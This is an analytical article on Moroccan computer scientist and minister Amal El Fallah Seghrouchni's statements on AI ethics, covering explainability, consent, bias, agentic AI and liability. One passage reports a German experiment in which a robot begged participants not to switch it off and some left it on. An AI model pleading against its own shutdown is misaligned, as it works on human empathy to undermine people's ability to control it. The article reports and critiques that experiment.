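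Shelley-Egan (2025) makes a different criticism in *The Risk of Ethicalisation in Ethical Engagement with Quantum Technologies*. She uses "ethicalisation" to mean treating a dispute as a matter for ethics and ethical experts and losing sight of the interests and politics behind it. She was writing about the ambition of "quantum for good", not about COMEST, but her warning applies well to the practical guide in Dolenc's draft, which the commission had not discussed when he published it. He compares ethics to quality control, which catches defects before a product leaves the factory, and cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a lesson. But Volkswagen deliberately installed software to cheat emissions tests because cheating was profitable, so the scandal did not come from an overlooked defect.

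Shelley-Egan's criticism applies less to the concept note than to the adopted report. In the note, the working group made the political claim that a small number of powerful actors should not decide how and where people use quantum computing. Those actors can more easily accept the values in the adopted report. A government that restricts exports of quantum hardware can endorse solidarity without changing its policy, and so can a company that decides who may rent its machines.

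## What she has said on AI ethics, and in which role

Only three of El Fallah Seghrouchni's public statements on AI ethics are linked to her seat on COMEST: a one-sentence message from 2020, an interview from 2021 and a set of slides that probably dates from 2023. She did not speak for the commission in any of them. She made her other statements as head of AI Movement or as a minister.

| Date | Occasion | Role | What survives |
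|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2020 | Message on joining COMEST | New COMEST member | One sentence |
| 21 June 2021 | Interview with a consultancy | Sorbonne professor, asked about COMEST | Full interview |
| 3 December 2021 | Human rights seminar, Rabat | Head of AI Movement | Written text |
| Probably 29 March 2023 | UN panel, Geneva | Head of AI Movement in the programme, COMEST member on her slides | Slides |
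| 12 December 2023 | Education colloquium, Rabat | Member of Morocco's education council | Title of a scheduled lecture |
| About August 2024 | Interview with a trade magazine | Head of AI Movement | Full interview |
| May 2026 | Remarks on public administration | Minister | Press summary |
| 7 July 2026 | UN dialogue on AI governance, Geneva | Minister | Government summary |

### As a member of COMEST

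When she joined COMEST, she wrote on Twitter that it was an honour to serve ethics at UNESCO, according to MAP and Hatim. The message did not mention AI.

Her fullest statement is *Ethics* (2021), an interview with Sofrecom, a consultancy owned by the French telecoms group Orange. Asked about COMEST, she said that it was working on connected devices and land use. She described the draft text on AI, which member states were then discussing, as UNESCO's and did not say she had worked on it. This fits MAP's report of her appointment, according to which UNESCO had chosen a different Moroccan academic, Fatima Roumate, to help draft the text. Asked about safeguards for AI, El Fallah Seghrouchni began her answer with "In my opinion", so the list she gave was her own.

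She traced the problem of explainability to the way companies sell AI. Google, Amazon and the other large American firms offer almost ready-to-use tools that let people who aren't experts run very sophisticated algorithms. Some of those algorithms reach conclusions in ways too complex for a human to explain, which became an ethical problem once they were widely used. But expertise doesn't solve it, because the engineers who build a large model often can't explain why it gave a particular answer either. She proposed regularly providing information that everyone can understand. That information could cover what a system is for and how often it is wrong, but it wouldn't tell applicants why a bank had turned them down.

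Most of her other safeguards concern consent. She wanted companies to collect only the data they need and to keep it for a limited time, and she wanted users to be able to withdraw consent and have their data corrected or erased. She also wanted technology to suit the "technological IQ" of its users, since people can't freely agree to something they don't understand.

She was worried about nudges, which she described as leading a person to "a decision that they mistakenly believe they have freely chosen". People can't withdraw consent to an influence they haven't noticed. A legal right not to be manipulated would give them some protection, and she pointed to Chile, whose Congress had presented a constitutional amendment to protect "mental identity". Someone would still have to detect the manipulation and distinguish it from ordinary advertising.

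The list also has nothing on enforcement. El Fallah Seghrouchni would let users demand that a company erase their data, but she named nobody they could turn to if it refused. Elizabeth Gibbons, who teaches at Harvard, reported the same omission in many ethics guidelines in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (CNDH, 2022), the proceedings of a seminar at Morocco's National Human Rights Council. She and a co-author examined 15 of about 160 guidelines on ethical AI. The eight that used an ethics framework instead of one based on human rights law offered no remedy to people whom an AI system had harmed.

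She accepted that efficiency and ethics often conflict, and said that speeding up innovation did not justify opening Pandora's box. She did not say how to weigh the two. Delay also harms people, such as patients who go without a diagnostic tool that works.

### The Geneva slides

El Fallah Seghrouchni's slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, list membership of COMEST as one of her four posts. The slides are undated, but they are on the website of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, and she was on a panel there on 29 March 2023. According to UNCTAD's *26th CSTD side event* (2023), the organisers' premise was that AI was developing without much input from most developing countries. UNCTAD's programme, *The multi-faceted implications of AI*, introduces her only as head of AI Movement. A UNESCO official sat on the same panel, so she was not there to represent UNESCO.

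Her main argument concerns what she calls "algorithmic subordination". She starts with aerospace, where engineers distinguish levels of automation by how much authority the machine has. She argues that AI has gone further, from systems that decide on their own to systems that also decide on a person's behalf, for example by choosing a school leaver's field of study or granting a loan. Algorithms thus affect social standards, the economy and regulation, yet fewer than 0.05% of the world's population can build them. She therefore asks to whom we entrust this governance.

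The question is a good one, but the percentage is poor evidence for it. It comes to about four million people, and more people than that program for a living. More importantly, people who can write an algorithm don't necessarily control it. A programmer at a bank builds the credit system that the bank orders. AI tools now let many more people write software, but this hasn't given them a say in how banks lend. Her examples also range from a drone that decides to launch a missile to a car that won't start until the driver buckles up. The car hardly belongs on the list, because it follows one fixed rule that anybody can understand and a legislature can change.

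She approaches gender mainly through bias. On her slide, she calls an algorithm an "opinion built into the programs". Her examples include language software that linked "woman" with words like "nanny" and "receptionist", and "man" with "philosopher" and "captain", and Amazon's recruitment program, which learned from data with unbalanced numbers of men and women. She also includes Google's favouring of its own shopping service, for which the European Commission fined it €2.4 billion in 2017, and calls this economic bias. This case differs from the others because more balanced data would not have stopped Google from promoting its own products.

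In 2021 she had called for the "eradication of any kind of bias". Developers can do a lot about cases like Amazon's, but they can't satisfy every reasonable standard of fairness at once. Suppose a lender's program approves 90% of the applicants who would repay and 10% of those who wouldn't, whichever group they belong to. In a group where 80 out of 100 would repay, it approves 74 people, of whom 2 default. In a group where 50 out of 100 would repay, it approves 50, of whom 5 default. The error rates are the same in both groups, but approved borrowers in the second group default almost four times as often. The lender can even out the default rates only by making the error rates unequal. Somebody has to choose between the two standards, and calling for the removal of all bias doesn't help them decide.

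Two other slides deal with how people and machines misread each other. In a German experiment, a robot begged people not to switch it off, and 13 out of 43 left it on. She asks whether empathy with robots endangers human communication. The experiment is weak support for that worry, since the other 30 switched the robot off and nobody tested how the participants treated people afterwards.

The second slide is about value alignment, which means making sure that a machine pursues its users' real goal. She adapts an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a parent who is running late tells a robot to make the child's dinner, but the only thing the robot could cook is the cat. Here she went beyond COMEST's 2019 study, which had little on this kind of safety. The example has dated, because today's language models can infer that a family doesn't want its pet cooked. The harder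 problem is whether a system that can infer what people want will act on it.

### Three conferences in Rabat

Peter-Paul Verbeek presented COMEST's work at the human rights council's seminar in December 2021. El Fallah Seghrouchni's text in the CNDH proceedings is about AI Movement and mostly describes the centre's tasks. The one figure relevant to ethics is the 90 of 360 hours that the centre's master's programme in AI governance devotes to data management, regulation and ethics combined.

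There is no evidence that she spoke at the council's conference on AI ethics in July 2022. CNDH's *International Colloquium on Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2022) names six speakers, including a different Seghrouchni, Omar, who heads Morocco's data protection authority. However, AI Movement was one of many partners, and she could have spoken later in the two-day event. She was not on the scientific committee that experts had set up the previous December to advise the council, although Verbeek was, according to CNDH's *Déclaration de Rabat* (2021).

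The evidence for the education council's colloquium of December 2023 is better but still incomplete. The programme, CSEFRS's *L’intelligence artificielle levier de transformation de l’éducation* (2023), lists her for a half-hour opening lecture on the scientific foundations of AI and its current challenges, but doesn't prove that she gave it. The organisers billed her as a member of their council and mentioned COMEST only in her biography. Ethics and regulation had a separate session that afternoon, in which a UNESCO official was scheduled to present the Recommendation.

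### As head of AI Movement

About two months before she became a minister, she gave an interview to the Moroccan trade magazine Industries.ma (*Interview with Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni*). When discussing ethical problems, she again named manipulation first, then harm to human dignity. She supported regulation partly because Moroccan products must meet international standards to be exported. She praised UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation as one of the most ambitious frameworks in the field but did not mention COMEST.

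Here inclusion is more about access than bias. Her example is Tarjwomen, a tool from her centre that lets rural women who can't read understand written documents. It applies her earlier demand that technology suit its users. But a woman who can't read the document depends on the tool and has no way to notice its mistakes. A mistake could be dangerous in a medical prescription, another of her examples.

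On Africa, she argues for building skills and infrastructure. She thought Morocco could lead the continent in AI but lacked trained people, and that poor internet connections held back rural areas. The Geneva slides have a similar message and include a project that estimates the distribution of wealth from satellite images. Maps of these estimates can help a government find poor districts that its surveys have missed. They are also hard to reconcile with her emphasis on consent, since nobody asks the residents whether they want to be mapped.

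Her HCSS biography lists her as a commissioner of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain and describes her as head of AI Movement, so she probably joined the commission before entering government. The commission's conclusions are collective. Her only known reference to military AI in her own work is the drone on her Geneva slide.

### As a minister

In office she talked more about what AI could do for the state. In May 2026 she said it could make public administration more efficient, simplify citizens' dealings with the state and increase transparency, according to H24info's *Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni* (2026). In 2021 she had treated transparency as something owed to users of AI. These ideas are compatible but different, since a chatbot that tells applicants how far their applications have got makes an office more open even if no one can explain the model that ranks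 the applications.

Her emphasis had changed more than her opinion. She had already praised AI's uses in medicine and industry in 2021, and her job now included promoting digital services. Two months later she returned to ethics at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, which brought together representatives of more than 170 countries, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Gouvernance de l'IA* (2026).

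There she made her most developed argument about responsibility, a subject missing from her list of safeguards in 2021. *المغرب يدعو إلى إرساء نموذج جديد لمساءلة أنظمة الذكاء الاصطناعي الوكيلة* (2026), a summary on the government portal Maroc.ma, presents it as Morocco's position. The argument concerns agentic AI, in which a network of programs carries out a task with little human input. Each agent handles its own part, so no single person directly makes the final decision. If the outcome is harmful, it may be impossible to establish where or when the error occurred, or how much each agent contributed. This is harder still when models have billions of parameters and when time passes between a cause and its effect. Morocco processes about 52 million administrative transactions a year, and tracing a fault at that scale would be a major challenge. She concluded that the world needs a new model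 of accountability, and called the issue probably one of the decade's greatest legal challenges.

This is a convincing account of how such systems fail, and it comes from someone who spent her career studying them. The legal conclusion is less secure, because a court doesn't have to find the faulty agent if the law makes one company liable for the whole system. The EU has partly done this. Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues (2026) explain in *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* that software and AI systems now count as products under EU liability law. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply the new directive, which makes a company that sells an agent under its own brand liable for injuries even if it was not at fault.

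The same directive also gives her position some support. It does not cover money a customer loses through an agent's mistake, and JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear such losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules but formally withdrew them in October 2025.

Her own example needs a new model least. If a ministry wrongly refuses someone a permit, the ministry made that decision, however many agents handled the file. Engineers need to trace the fault to repair the system, but the applicant can appeal without waiting for them. The Recommendation already requires that a person or legal entity remain responsible.

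In November 2026 her successor, Ahmed Rahhou, said that Morocco's AI regulation would not impose obligations on global companies, Hespress reported. Without such obligations, Moroccan organisations that use foreign AI models would have to bear most of the responsibility.
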